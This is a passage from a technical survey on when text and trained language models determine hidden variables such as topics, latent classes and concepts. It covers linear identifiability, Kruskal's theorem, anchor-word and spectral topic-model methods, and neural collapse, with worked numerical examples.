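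log [p(easy|x) / p(easiest|x)] = β · log [p(lucky|x) / p(luckiest|x)].

Two pairs of meaningless strings could satisfy the same equation. The parallel vectors reflect a symmetry in the probabilities, which presumably comes from how people write. Describing that symmetry does not require mentioning a hidden variable for the superlative.

They treat probes in a similar way. Take a text s and a question q, such as "Is the text written in English?" A model represents the question linearly if its vector after reading the question is a linear function of its vector before reading it, plus a constant, at least in the directions that affect the answer:

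f(s followed by q) = A_q f(s) + a_q.

A linear probe of f(s) can then reproduce the model's own probabilities of "yes" and "no" before the question appears. Under the diversity condition, either every model with the same predictions has this property for a given question, or none does. The theorem doesn't settle which, and Marconato and colleagues leave open why language models have such properties.

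The football and cooking language is an example of "none". Its four words provide three independent differences, so a model that meets the diversity condition has a representation with three entries. Each entry is a weighted sum of log-ratios between words. Those log-ratios level off at 2.30 while the log-odds of football keep growing, so no linear probe can equal the log-odds in any such model that predicts correctly.

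### What changes without diversity

Now suppose the model has four entries, the log-probabilities of "goal", "team", "salt" and "oven", as in the earlier example of a predictor that contains only word probabilities. Adding the same number to all four entries doesn't change the predictions, because the softmax depends only on their differences. This number can vary arbitrarily between contexts. If we choose it so that the entries average to the log-odds of football, a linear probe can read the log-odds perfectly, but if we choose it so that they always average to zero, no linear probe can. Two models that make identical predictions can therefore differ in whether a linear probe can read the log-odds.

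Marconato and colleagues characterise this freedom in general. Only part of each representation and part of each output vector contribute to the dot products between representations and differences of output vectors. Two models give the same predictions exactly when suitable invertible linear maps relate their contributing parts, even if their representations have different numbers of entries. The rest can change arbitrarily, even nonlinearly, so the all-or-none theorem applies only to properties that lie inside the contributing part.

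They call the dimension of the contributing part the effective complexity. All models with the same predictions have the same effective complexity, but it isn't the number of hidden variables. In the four-word language, the effective complexity is three, even though a single number, the posterior probability of football, determines every prediction.

Trained models are more regular than these theorems require. Researchers often find parallel differences by plotting the directions in which whole vectors vary most, and large distortions outside the contributing part would dominate such plots and hide the pattern. Marconato and colleagues suggest that practical models may happen to meet the diversity condition, or that the architecture or training algorithm favours some of the equivalent solutions. Either way, the shape of a trained representation can carry information that its predictions don't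 determine. A theory of hidden variables is therefore still possible, but it would have to explain which of the equivalent solutions training tends to produce, as well as what prediction requires.

### Close predictions with dissimilar representations

So far the two models had identical predictions, which never happens in practice. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that two models with nearly identical predictions need not have nearly equivalent representations, when closeness is measured by the usual Kullback–Leibler divergence.

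Their construction uses four words. In one model, the output vectors of "goal", "team", "salt" and "oven" have length ρ and point north, east, south and west. Each word is the likely next word in one of four contexts, and each context's representation is a unit vector pointing in the same direction as its word. In a second model, "team" and "salt" swap directions, and so do their contexts. No linear map turns one set of representations into the other. The contexts for "goal" and "salt" point in opposite directions in the first model, and a linear map would keep them opposite, but in the second model they are at right angles.

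The predictions nevertheless converge as ρ grows, while the representations stay the same. With ρ = 3, both models give "goal" a probability of 90.7% in its context, but one gives "team" 4.5% and the other gives it 0.2%, and the divergence is 0.129. With ρ = 10, both give "goal" 99.99% and the divergence is 0.0005.

Nielsen and colleagues simulated a pair of this kind. As they raised ρ from 3 to 18, the divergence fell from 0.8866 to 0.0001, but their measure of dissimilarity, which runs from 0 to 1, never dropped below 0.999.

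The trouble arises because the proof of linear identifiability uses log-ratios of word probabilities, including those of very unlikely words. When ρ is 10, the log-ratio of "goal" to "team" in the "goal" context is 10 in one model and 20 in the other. The divergence weights each word by its probability, so this large difference adds almost nothing to it. The case matters for language because many contexts leave only a few plausible next words.

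Nielsen and colleagues therefore propose a distance that gives rare words as much weight as common ones. For each word y, let σ(y) be the standard deviation, across contexts, of its log-ratio to a reference word. The main part of the distance is the largest standard deviation across contexts of

log p(y|x) / σ(y) − log p′(y|x) / σ′(y),

together with the same quantity for the reference word and corresponding terms that exchange the roles of words and contexts. If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity between the representations is at most 2dε, once one has expressed each representation through its log-ratios. In the compass example, raising ρ stretches all the log-ratios equally, so the distance doesn't shrink.

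This guarantee is too demanding to be very useful for a large model. With 768 entries, the bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.00065, and the theorem also requires the distance to cover all but one of the words. Nielsen and colleagues say the bound isn't tight and expect that a better one exists.

Their evidence from trained networks is mixed. They trained image classifiers with two-entry representations on ten classes and found two runs that had nearly equal test losses, 1.19 and 1.18, but arranged the classes differently. In one run the trucks lay between cars and ships, and in the other between cars and horses. But the divergence between these two models was about 1.13, so their predictions weren't close. The example therefore shows only that equal losses don't imply equal predictions, which is a weaker point than the theorem's. In simulations with 4 to 18 classes, wider networks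 made predictions that were closer to each other and learned more similar representations. So although the compass construction is possible, ordinary training may seldom produce anything like it.

### Errors that the loss barely registers

A model can also have a nearly perfect loss and still be wrong about the hidden variables. Cai and Shi (2026), in *An Identifiability Theory of Masked Prediction*, study models that fill in missing words from visible ones. Suppose a collection contains code and prose, and a model has learned both perfectly but misestimates how common each is. If the visible words are always enough to identify code, this error hardly affects the model's predictions, an effect Cai and Shi call mode blindness.

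Suppose a model of the four-word language starts with a one-third probability that a text is about football, when in fact half of texts are. With no context, it gives "goal" a probability of 20% instead of 27.5%. After five typical football words, its odds for football are 3,400 to one instead of 6,800 to one, but its next-word probabilities are off by less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

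Cai and Shi prove that the excess loss from such an error shrinks exponentially with the smallest number of visible words, provided that larger contexts identify the class with exponentially growing certainty. But the total variation distance between the model's distribution over whole texts and the true one can stay at 0.25 or more. Hiding nearly all the words in some training examples remedies this. In an experiment on artificial sequences of 63 symbols, only the class frequency was free to change. With 31 symbols always visible, the predicted time to halve the error was 1.11 billion training steps. When a tenth of the examples showed only one symbol, the prediction fell to 770 steps, and the actual median was 900.

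This problem affects a next-word predictor less, because it has to predict the opening words of a text with little or no context. But the signal is weak there as well. The mistaken belief about football adds at most 0.085 bits to the total loss on a document, however long the document is. In a thousand-word document, that is less than 0.0001 bits per word.

Hong (2026), in *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models*, considers models that feed their hidden state back into themselves for several steps without outputting a word. Hong shows that training such a model to predict its own next hidden state does not determine the state uniquely. The state can still be transformed by the same invertible linear maps, and the best linear forecast of the next state changes with it. A model can even reach zero error on this task by keeping its hidden state constant, although its word predictions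 are then no better than predictions from overall word frequencies.

Conversely, a model may predict the next word perfectly while its hidden state contains an extra part that doesn't affect that prediction, like the number we added to all four entries above. In Hong's example, this part takes a random step each time, but the model forecasts no change. After eight steps without a word, the forecast's expected squared error is eight times the error after one step. The usual training loss doesn't measure this error.

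### The same representation or the true variables

*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* turns its distinction between a repeatable representation and a correct one into two definitions that allow for small errors. Let h stand for any map in an allowed group, such as the rotations. A representation is statistically identifiable up to that group, with error ε, if any two optimal models satisfy

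‖f − h(f′)‖ ≤ ε for some h.

It is structurally identifiable if every optimal model instead satisfies

‖h(f) − u‖ ≤ ε for some h,

where u is the vector of hidden variables that produced the data. The four-word language separates the two. All three-entry models with correct predictions agree exactly, up to a linear map. If we count the log-odds of football as the true variable, none of them recovers it, even approximately, because it has no upper limit and the representation does.

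The paper also extends statistical identifiability to earlier layers, which the theorem of Roeder and colleagues doesn't cover. If a network's outputs are identifiable and the layers above a given point stretch or shrink small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L, the vectors at that point are approximately the same in every optimal model, up to rotations, reflections and shifts. The error is proportional to √(2L + L²), so it is zero only if the later layers preserve distances.

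This still leaves the axes undetermined. The researchers propose to choose them by independent component analysis, or ICA, which looks for axes along which the data vary as independently as possible. Applied to two separate training runs, it should find the same axes apart from their order and sign. They tried this on two versions of Pythia-160M, a small language model, and measured the average mismatch as a share of the overall spread of the vectors:

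| Map between the two runs | Remaining mismatch |
|---|---|
| Reordering the entries | 0.219 |
| Independent component analysis | 0.202 |
| Best rotation | 0.150 |
| Best linear map | 0.131 |

ICA achieved a quarter of the best rotation's improvement without using any matched examples. Even the best linear map left a mismatch of 13%, compared with 3.6% for a pair of image models, so these two language models were far from linearly equivalent.

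A method such as ICA partly addresses the opposing view's objection, because it gives a reason to prefer some axes over others. But that reason comes from outside the prediction task, and the method may pick the wrong axes if the true variables depend on one another, as subject and style do in most text. To get from statistical to structural identifiability, the paper has to assume that the true variables are independent and not normally distributed, that they generate the data through a smooth map that roughly preserves distances, and that the network reconstructs its input perfectly. Next-word predictors don't reconstruct their input, so this result doesn't cover them.

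### The reply: assumptions about how data cluster

Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need to Invert the Data Generating Process*, object that the theorem of Roeder and colleagues compares learned representations only with each other. They show that ordinary classification training can recover the true latent variables up to a linear map, given these assumptions about the data:

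- **Classes.** There are finitely many, and each item belongs to exactly one.
- **Class centres.** Each class c has a centre v_c, a vector of length one. The centres are numerous and spread out.
- **Latent variables.** Each item has a hidden vector z of length one, which clusters around its class centre with probability density proportional to exp(κ v_c·z). The number κ sets how tight the clusters are.
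- **Generation.** A fixed function turns z into the observed item, and different values of z never produce the same item.

If the classes are also equally common, Bayes' rule gives the probability of a class as

p(c|z) = exp(κ v_c·z) / Σ exp(κ v_c′·z), with the sum over all classes c′.

This is exactly the softmax form, with z as the representation and κv_c as the output vector, so a network that computes z reaches the lowest possible loss. The centres are spread out, so the diversity condition holds, and by linear identifiability every other optimal network computes a linear map of z. When the true variables are one of the optimal solutions, the opposing view's argument therefore proves that every optimal network recovers them up to a linear map.

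In simulations with five latent variables and 100 classes, a linear map from the trained network's representation explained 99.8% of the variation in the true variables. With 20 latent variables it explained 82.1%, and with much tighter clusters (κ = 50) only 65.5%, although both cases meet the assumptions. In tests on computer-generated images, the researchers trained networks only to name an object's category. For one set of images, a linear readout of the object's size had a correlation of 0.99 with the true size, compared with 0.21 for a readout from the raw pixels. They did not compare against an untrained network here, which matters because Kutluozen and colleagues found that linear probes can recover latent variables even from random weights. Reizinger and colleagues did include untrained networks in their tests on photographs. Properties such as shape were usually easier to read from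 the trained networks, but brightness was readable without any training.

The assumptions fit language less well than they fit pictures of objects. In a language model, the next word replaces the class, so all contexts that lead to "the" would have to cluster around a single point, and "the" would have to be no more common than "oven". A separate bias for each word could account for unequal frequencies, but not for the variety of contexts. The key assumption also gives the data the same form as the network's last layer. Like the log-posterior theorem for discrete concepts, the result shows what training recovers if the world has a certain structure, but whether the world has that structure is still an open question.

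Even complete success would not determine the axes of z, because the theorem recovers z only up to a linear map. When Reizinger and colleagues restrict the output vectors to length one, the only remaining ambiguity is rotation, reflection and a change of scale. These preserve angles, but a rotation can still replace separate axes for French and past tense with two axes that each mix both.

### True variables as reference points

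In *Position*, a 2026 paper on causal claims in interpretability research, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues suggest a way to use such theorems without settling whether their "true" variables exist. They take identifiability to concern what one can recover in the same form from every explanation that fits the evidence, and they treat whether the recovered thing exists as a separate question. The "true" variables can then serve as reference points for comparing representations.

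The variables one can recover also depend on the available tests. Joshi and colleagues compare this to having two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. They look and weigh the same, and only a magnet reveals the difference. Similarly, a method can't separate sentiment from topic if the two always change together in its data. If every football text in a collection were in English and every cooking text in French, someone who had only that collection couldn't distinguish subject from language. A football match report in French would show that the two can vary independently.

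## When text determines its latent classes and topics

If subject and language always vary together in a collection of texts, no reader can separate them from that collection alone. Whether hidden variables are identifiable depends only on the exact probabilities of the texts. A perfect next-word predictor gives those probabilities, because multiplying its predictions for each word gives the probability of the whole text. Its outputs are therefore enough to identify any hidden variable that can be identified from the texts, and better prediction could not identify the others.

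### Why two words are not enough

Take a language with only two words, "goal" and "salt", and two equally likely classes. "Goal" has probability 0.8 in one class and 0.2 in the other. If every text has two words, "goal goal" has probability 0.5 × 0.8² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.34. "Salt salt" has the same probability, and the two mixed texts have probability 0.16 each.

In a different model, one class has weight 0.36 and uses "goal" with probability 0.9, and the other has weight 0.64 and uses it with probability 0.275. This model also gives "goal goal" a probability of 0.36 × 0.9² + 0.64 × 0.275² = 0.34, and it matches the first model on the other three texts. The two models differ in how common each class is and how often it uses each word, but no number of two-word texts can distinguish them.

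Three-word texts can. "Goal goal goal" has probability 0.260 under the original classes and 0.276 under the alternative. One can even solve for the classes. Let p and q be the probabilities of "goal" in the two classes, and let m₁, m₂ and m₃ be the overall probabilities of one, two and three "goals" in a row. Both p and q satisfy t² = (p + q)t − pq, and averaging this equation over the classes gives

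m₂ = (p + q)m₁ − pq,
m₃ = (p + q)m₂ − pq·m₁.

With m₁ = 0.5, m₂ = 0.34 and m₃ = 0.26, the only solution is p + q = 1 and pq = 0.16, so the probabilities must be 0.8 and 0.2.

With m classes, a two-word language has 2m − 1 unknowns: m probabilities of "goal" and m − 1 free class weights. Texts of n words supply only n independent numbers, the probabilities of one to n "goals" in a row, because word order doesn't matter. So each text must have at least 2m − 1 words. *Generalized Identifiability Bounds for Mixture Models with Grouped Samples* (Vandermeulen and Saitenmacher, 2022) recounts earlier proofs that 2m − 1 words are also enough for any vocabulary, assuming only that the classes differ.

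This guarantee only rules out alternatives with m classes or fewer. For example, suppose three classes with weights of 18%, 64% and 18% use "goal" always, half the time and never, respectively. They give every three-word text the same probability as the original two classes do. The probabilities differ for four-word texts: four "goals" in a row have probability 0.206 under two classes and 0.220 under three. In general, 2m words per text are enough to rule out every alternative, however many classes it has.

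A larger vocabulary usually reduces the number of words each text must contain to determine the classes. Vandermeulen and Saitenmacher prove that if there are m classes and every k of their word distributions are linearly independent, (2m − 1)/(k − 1) words per text, rounded up, are enough, and that no smaller number works in every case. For 100 classes, this means 199 words with no independence assumption, 20 if every eleven distributions are independent, and three if all hundred are. A two-word vocabulary is the worst case because no three distributions over two words can be independent. With a vocabulary of many thousands of words, randomly chosen distributions are independent with probability one, as long as there are no more classes than vocabulary words.

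### Kruskal's theorem

The probabilities of all two-word texts form a table, with the first word down the side and the second across the top. In the latent class model, this table is a sum of r simpler tables, one per class. Joseph Kruskal pointed out that such a sum is never unique when there are two or more classes. With three words, the probabilities form a cube, and the corresponding sum is often unique.

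Kruskal's theorem, on which Allman and colleagues base their results, gives a sufficient condition. For each of the three positions, let M_j be the table with one row per class, listing the word probabilities at that position. The Kruskal rank I_j is the largest number such that every set of I_j rows is linearly independent. If every class has positive probability and

I₁ + I₂ + I₃ ≥ 2r + 2,

the distribution of the three words determines all the class probabilities and word distributions, apart from the names of the classes.

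In the four-word language, football and cooking have rank 2 at each position, and the three ranks sum to the required 6. Adding hockey raises each rank to 3, and the sum of 9 exceeds the required 8. Three-word texts therefore determine all three classes, even though football and hockey use nearly the same words. The overlap only increases the number of texts needed to measure the differences.

If the third class is instead an even blend of football and cooking, three-word texts no longer meet the theorem's condition. Any two of the class distributions are linearly independent but all three together are not, so each word has Kruskal rank 2 and the ranks add up to only 6. Five-word texts do meet the condition if we treat the first two words as one observation, the next two as a second, and the last word as a third. Each pair has Kruskal rank 3, so the ranks add up to 3 + 3 + 2 = 8.

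Allman and colleagues use the same grouping to prove generic identifiability for many models. If each of p observed variables has κ possible values, the parameters of an r-class model are generically identifiable when

p ≥ 2⌈log_κ r⌉ + 1,

where the brackets mean rounding up. This explains why biologists could use such models to identify bacteria from lists of yes-or-no traits, although statisticians knew that some parameter values were not identifiable. Counting unknowns would not have been a safe guide. A model with three classes and four yes-or-no variables has 14 parameters, and a distribution over four such variables has 15 free values, so there appear to be enough equations. But the model's distributions fill only 13 dimensions, so infinitely many parameter values share each typical distribution.

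The formula holds generically when each position can have its own word distributions, but the latent class model for text uses the same ones at every position. Models with this restriction form a set of measure zero among the unrestricted ones, so the theorem could fail for all of them. It does fail with a two-word vocabulary and four classes, where the formula gives five as the number of positions needed, but texts with shared word distributions need 2 × 4 − 1 = 7 words. For realistic vocabularies, three words are generically enough with or without shared distributions.

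### Hidden states that change

For hidden Markov models, Allman and colleagues keep only the hidden state at the middle word. Given that state, the words before it, the middle word and the words after it are independent, so Kruskal's theorem applies to these three groups. If there are r states and κ words, 2k + 1 consecutive words generically determine the model whenever

C(k + κ − 1, κ − 1) ≥ r,

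where C is the number of combinations. Ten states and a four-word vocabulary require five consecutive words. An older bound of 2r − 1, which ignores the size of the vocabulary, would require 19.

The football and cooking language has an invertible transition table if the subject stays the same from word to word with probability 0.9, but it becomes an important exception if that probability is 0.5. The next subject then doesn't depend on the current one, so the words are independent, and a single class with averaged word probabilities produces the same distribution of texts.

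These theorems also exclude states that never change, so they don't cover the theory of Xie and colleagues, where each document keeps its class throughout. A model the theorems exclude can still be identifiable. For example, three words usually determine the latent class model, even though its state never changes. The theorems leave open whether text determines the classes of documents that combine a fixed class with changing states.

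### Topics that can be blurred or sharpened

When documents mix topics, making them longer no longer solves the problem. Suppose every document's share of football lies between 0.3 and 0.7. Call the football topic A and the cooking topic B, and consider two other topics:

A′ = 0.8A + 0.2B and B′ = 0.2A + 0.8B.

A document with share θ of A has the same word probabilities as one with share (θ − 0.2)/0.6 of A′. As θ runs from 0.3 to 0.7, the new share runs from 0.17 to 0.83, so it is always a valid proportion. Both pairs of topics explain the collection equally well, even if the documents are infinitely long, but "salt" has a probability of 5% under A and 14% under A′.

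A document purely about football would rule out A′, because its share of A′ would have to be 133%. But it would not rule out topics that are sharper than the true ones. Take

A″ = (10A − B)/9 and B″ = (10B − A)/9.

A″ gives "goal" 55%, "team" 43.9%, "oven" 1.1% and "salt" 0%, and B″ is its mirror image. A pure football document is ten parts A″ to one part B″. So even a collection with every possible mixture of football and cooking does not determine the topics without a further assumption.

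Assuming that some documents are pure selects the narrowest pair of topics that still covers every document, while requiring anchor words selects the widest pair that the vocabulary allows. In this language, purity gives A and B, and anchor words give A″ and B″, under which "goal" and "salt" each belong to a single topic. The two assumptions give the same topics only if the true topics satisfy both.

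### How anchor words determine the topics

The singular value decomposition behind latent semantic indexing finds the space that the topics span, but not the topics themselves. In *Learning Topic Models*, Arora, Ge and Moitra (2012) showed how to recover the topics when each has an anchor word, which is a word that appears in no other topic. This assumption is weaker than the ε-separability of Papadimitriou and colleagues because it lets topics share most of their vocabulary.

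For a small example, suppose football uses "goal" 60% of the time and "team" 40%, while cooking uses "salt" 80% of the time and "team" 20%. "Goal" and "salt" are anchor words. If documents mix the two topics and every split is equally likely, the probabilities of a second word given a first are:

| First word | "goal" next | "team" next | "salt" next |
|---|---|---|---|
| goal | 0.400 | 0.333 | 0.267 |
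| team | 0.333 | 0.311 | 0.356 |
| salt | 0.200 | 0.267 | 0.533 |

The row for "team" is two-thirds of the "goal" row plus one-third of the "salt" row. These weights are the probabilities that an occurrence of "team" came from football or from cooking. "Team" makes up 30% of all words, so occurrences of "team" from football make up 20%. "Goal" makes up another 30%, all from football, which brings football's total to 50%. Dividing the 30% and the 20% by this total recovers the football topic, which is 60% "goal" and 40% "team".

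Nobody has to know the anchor words beforehand. Every row is a weighted average of the anchor words' rows, so those rows are the corners of the shape that all the rows form together. *Learning Topic Models* and *A Practical Algorithm for Topic Modeling with Provable Guarantees* (2012) both build on this geometry. In matrix form, the table of word pairs is

Q = A R Aᵀ,

where A now stands for the table of word probabilities with one column per topic, and R lists the average products of topic shares. The method works for correlated topics too, but R must be invertible. If every document had the same mixture, for instance, all the rows would be identical and there would be no corners to find.

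Arora and colleagues consider anchor words plausible because a typical vocabulary has thousands of words and a typical topic model has only 50 to 100 topics. "Soccer", for example, could be an anchor word for sports. They add that fitted topic models usually have such words. With two topics, however, this is weak evidence, because one can always find a pair with anchor words by moving outward along the line through both topics until some word's probability reaches zero at each end, as at A″ and B″. No collection with two topics can therefore contradict the assumption, even if the true topics violate it.

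The anchor-word assumption is easier to test with three or more topics, because the words' rows may then form a shape with more corners than there are topics. Ke and Wang (2017), in *A New SVD Approach to Optimal Topic Estimation*, plotted ratios of singular vectors, for which anchor words again lie at the corners, using 2,246 news articles and 3,193 abstracts from statistics journals. They reported a clear simplex, the generalisation of a triangle, in both collections. In the news articles, the words nearest the three corners suggested crime, politics and finance. This supports the assumption for broad subjects, though they chose three topics partly because the results looked the most reasonable.

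The assumption also requires more documents when anchor words are rare. In the bound of Arora and colleagues, the number of documents needed grows with the inverse sixth power of the anchor words' probability, so halving that probability multiplies the number by 64. With unlimited text this doesn't matter, since any positive probability is enough. *Anchor-Free Correlated Topic Modeling* (Huang, Fu and Sidiropoulos, 2016) also uses only word pairs but replaces the anchor-word assumption with a milder condition. It reports better topics than earlier methods found on two collections of news articles.

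Even when the texts determine the topics, a document of limited length leaves its own proportions uncertain, as Arora and colleagues point out.

### Assuming how topics combine

We can also choose between A and A″ by assuming something about the proportions. *A Spectral Algorithm for Latent Dirichlet Allocation* (Anandkumar, Foster and colleagues, 2012) does this for LDA, where the proportions follow a Dirichlet distribution with parameters α₁, …, α_k. Its method works without anchor words, as long as the topics are linearly independent and the total α₀ = α₁ + … + α_k is known.

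The difficulty with mixtures is that two words from a document may come from different topics. The method removes these cases by subtracting a correction from the table of word pairs:

corrected pairs = E[x₁x₂ᵀ] − (α₀/(α₀ + 1)) μμᵀ.

Here x₁ and x₂ are vectors that mark which words occurred, and μ lists the overall word frequencies. Suppose there are two topics, football and cooking, and every split of a document between them is equally likely, so α₀ is 2. The probability that the first word comes from football and the second from cooking is 1/6. The correction subtracts (2/3) × (1/2) × (1/2), which is also 1/6, so the terms that pair different topics cancel.

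The corrected pair table has the same form as the one for documents with one topic each. After a similar correction to the table of word triples, the third word determines the topics, as it did for latent classes, so three words per document are enough. In practice, one singular value decomposition rescales the space so that the topics become perpendicular, and a second finds their directions. The corrected pair table also gives the individual values of α.

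If the true shares of football are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the shares of A″ are spread evenly from 0.09 to 0.91, which no Dirichlet distribution allows. The Dirichlet assumption therefore rules out A″ for a reason unrelated to its words. Anandkumar and colleagues show that if the hidden vector had a normal distribution instead, one could transform it by any invertible matrix, undo the change in the word table, and leave the distribution of texts unchanged.

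Real topics probably don't follow a Dirichlet distribution closely. Articles about football clubs discuss finance more often than they discuss cooking, and a Dirichlet distribution can't express that preference. Huang and colleagues object that the third-order methods depend on uncorrelated topics, which can be unrealistic, and that statistics on word triples are hard to estimate reliably.

### A dominant topic and catchwords

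In *A provable SVD-based algorithm for learning topics in dominant admixture corpus*, Bansal, Bhattacharyya and Kannan (2014) consider anchor words too demanding. If "run" were the anchor for baseball with a probability of 10%, every tenth word of a baseball article would have to be "run". They find it more realistic for a group of words such as "run", "hit" and "score" to have a combined probability of 10%. These catchwords may appear under other topics, but each must be clearly more frequent under its own topic than under the others. In the four-word language, "goal" and "team" are catchwords for football.

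Each document must also have a dominant topic. Their conditions would allow, for example, a collection in which the dominant topic makes up at least 40% of every document, no other topic exceeds 30%, and catchwords are at most a twentieth as frequent under other topics. The method then works in four steps:

1. For each word, find a threshold that separates documents that use it often from the rest, and discard the counts below it.
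2. Group the documents by dominant topic, using a singular value decomposition and clustering.
3. Take the words that are much more frequent in one group than in the others as its catchwords.
4. Average the documents in which a topic's catchwords are most frequent.

The last step works only if some documents are almost entirely about one topic. In the example above, a small fraction of the documents on each topic would have to be at least 96% about that topic. Bansal and colleagues call this condition "in a sense necessary" for identifiability, and the blurred topics A′ and B′ show why. Bansal and colleagues also need a technical condition on how word frequencies vary within a topic, which they say holds in their data.

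The result is approximate. If the purest documents devote a share δ to other topics, the bound on the total error over k topics is of order kδ, and collecting more documents of the same kind doesn't reduce it. This guarantee is weaker than the one anchor words provide, but newspaper articles and encyclopedia entries plausibly meet its assumptions.

### Several discrete variables at once

One can apply Kruskal's theorem to K binary concepts by treating each of their 2^K configurations as a latent class. But knowing the configurations does not by itself reveal the concepts. For example, someone who could recognise four kinds of text would still have to discover that they are the combinations of two languages and two tenses.

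In *Deep Discrete Encoders*, Lee and Gu (2025) solve this by limiting which observed variables depend on which hidden concepts. An observed variable is a "pure child" of a concept if it depends on that concept alone. Their theorem requires each concept to have two pure children, and any two configurations of the concepts to differ in their effect on the remaining observed variables.

These conditions satisfy Kruskal's theorem. One pure child from each concept forms a group that distinguishes all 2^K configurations, so the group has Kruskal rank 2^K. The other pure children form a second group with the same rank. The theorem requires the ranks of three groups to sum to at least 2 × 2^K + 2, so the remaining variables need a rank of only 2, which they have if no two configurations give them the same distribution.

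The model can have several layers, in which broad concepts influence narrower ones. Once the observed data determine the distribution of the lowest hidden layer, one can treat that layer as observed and repeat the argument for the layer above. When Lee and Gu fitted the model to word counts from newsgroup posts, it produced a broad topic they labelled "tech", with "graphics" and "space" beneath it.

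Pure children are hard to find among words. For example, in a collection of English and French texts, "yesterday" depends on both tense and language, because it hardly ever occurs in French. Lee and Gu therefore prove a generic version that does not require pure children. It requires two separate groups of observed variables. Within each group, it must be possible to pair every concept with a different variable that depends on it. Each concept must also have at least one further variable that depends on it.

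*Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (Zhang, Wang and Gu, 2026) also lets the hidden variables influence one another, as when the language of a text makes some subjects more likely. Its generic theorem similarly requires every concept to affect enough observed variables. It also requires that no concept's set of affected variables contain another's. For 27 binary concepts, 55 observed variables can be enough.

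Three binary concepts have eight configurations. The proof first uses an argument like Kruskal's to determine these configurations but not their names, which leaves 40,320 ways to assign the eight combinations of values to them. The condition on the sets rules out all but 48 of these, which differ only in the order of the concepts or in swapping the two values of some of them. A further assumption, that a concept's presence raises the variables it affects, determines which value means the concept is present, leaving only the six orderings of the three concepts.

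The condition on the sets excludes artificial concepts. Suppose we replace tense with a variable that records whether a text is French and past or English and present. This variable and language together still describe the same four kinds of text. But anything that depended only on tense would then depend on both variables, so the set for language would contain the set for the new variable, which the condition forbids.

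Natural text can violate this condition. Language changes the frequency of almost every word, so its set may contain every other concept's set. We might then be able to distinguish two kinds of English text and two kinds of French text, but not tell which French kind corresponds to the English past tense. A feature that depends on tense but not on language could help match them. Years written in digits, such as 1945, might be such a feature if they are more common in texts about the past and equally common in both languages.

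### Why discrete variables can be fixed up to renaming

When these conditions hold, much less remains uncertain than for continuous variables. Suppose a text's formality is a number between 0 and 1. Replacing the number with its square and adjusting the generator to match changes nothing in the texts, so we can't tell from them that one document is twice as formal as another. Zhang and colleagues explain that theorems about continuous latent variables typically leave each variable open to this kind of change. For a variable with two values, the only possible change is to swap the values' names.

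If a class is identifiable, so is the posterior probability that a given text belongs to it. For example, if the texts determine which class is French, they also determine the probability that a given text is French. This is a stronger guarantee than linear identifiability gives for a model's representation, but it doesn't imply that the representation encodes this probability in any particular form.

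### Choices in written reasoning

In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to reasoning traces, the written steps by which a language model solves a problem. In their model, each step reflects hidden choices of what operation to perform and which earlier result to use. After 2(x + 3) = 14, for example, the line x + 3 = 7 reflects a choice to divide first, while 2x + 6 = 14 reflects a choice to expand first. They prove that, under eight conditions, the traces determine these choices and how they depend on one another, up to renaming.

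Every choice needs a cue, an observed variable that belongs to that choice alone and has more possible values than the choice does. Holding fixed the other variables that help express the choice leaves the choice as the only possible link between the cue and the rest of the trace. The table of cue values against the rest of the trace then breaks down into fewer simple tables than the cue has values, which shows that a hidden variable connects the cue to the rest of the trace. Cue values that lead to the same predictions about the rest of the trace belong to the same choice. Repeating this from the bottom up recovers higher-level choices, such as an overall strategy.

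Some of the conditions are very strong. One requires each choice to be a deterministic function of the text that expresses it, so reading the whole trace leaves no uncertainty about the choices. Another requires two passages to have the same observable consequences exactly when they express the same choice, which is close to what the proof has to establish.

Kong and colleagues also show that curated examples can leave the full distribution of valid solutions undetermined. Developers often fine-tune (further train) a model on a few selected solutions to each problem. If these examples cover 60% of the probability of all valid solutions, they are equally consistent with a world in which the remaining solutions don't exist. The total variation distance between the two worlds' solution distributions is 0.4, and more examples of the same kind can't reduce it. The same problem affects any filtered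 collection of text, whose distribution may differ from the one a researcher wants to understand.

The following table compares the main assumptions, including how well they seem to fit natural text:

| Assumption | What the texts then determine | Plausibility for natural text |
|---|---|---|
| One class per text, independent words within a class, linearly independent word distributions | Classes and their frequencies, from three-word texts | Independent distributions are likely with a large vocabulary, but texts mix subjects and word order matters |
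| Hidden Markov model outside the exceptional cases | Word and transition probabilities, from short runs of words | Reasonable for some local patterns, poor for properties that last a whole document |
| An anchor word for every topic | Topics, even correlated ones, from word pairs | Good for broad subjects with technical terms, doubtful for style or closely related subjects |
| Dirichlet proportions with a known total, linearly independent topics | Topics and the distribution of mixtures, from three-word texts | Convenient, but real topics are correlated |
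| A dominant topic, catchwords and some nearly pure documents | Topics, approximately | Good for news and reference articles, weaker for conversation and fiction |
| Discrete concepts that each affect several features, with no concept's set containing another's | Concepts and their dependencies, up to renaming | Doubtful where one concept, such as language, affects almost every word |
| Choices that the text fully reveals, each with its own cue | The choices and their hierarchy, up to renaming | Possible for routine mathematics, unlikely for ordinary prose |

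## Whether trained models hold the predicted structure

Even if text determines its hidden variables, a trained network may not represent them. Whether it does depends on what training produces before it reaches the optimum, and how well we can tell depends on what linear probes and sparse autoencoders can show.

### When every context has one next word

A long context almost never appears twice in a training collection. If a match report contains "the substitute came on and scored a late goal", the text up to "late" has only one observed continuation, "goal". A network that could memorise every context would minimise its training loss by giving each observed word a probability of one, even though "winner" or "penalty" could also have come next.

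In studies of image classifiers, the last layer approaches a pattern called neural collapse when each image has exactly one label, the labels are equally common and training continues long after the network fits its data. Images with the same label move toward a single point, and the points for different labels become equally far apart, so cars are as far from trucks as from dogs. With eight labels, any two points are about 98 degrees apart, measured from their common centre.

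In a language model, the label is the next word. After complete collapse, contexts followed by "goal" would be as far from those followed by "team" as from those followed by "salt". A linear probe could still separate football words from cooking words, because it can divide equally spaced points into any two groups. But the probe would class a football text that continued with "salt" as a cooking text. In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) ask how language models come to represent similarities between contexts when the theory predicts that training erases them.

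### Contexts that share next words

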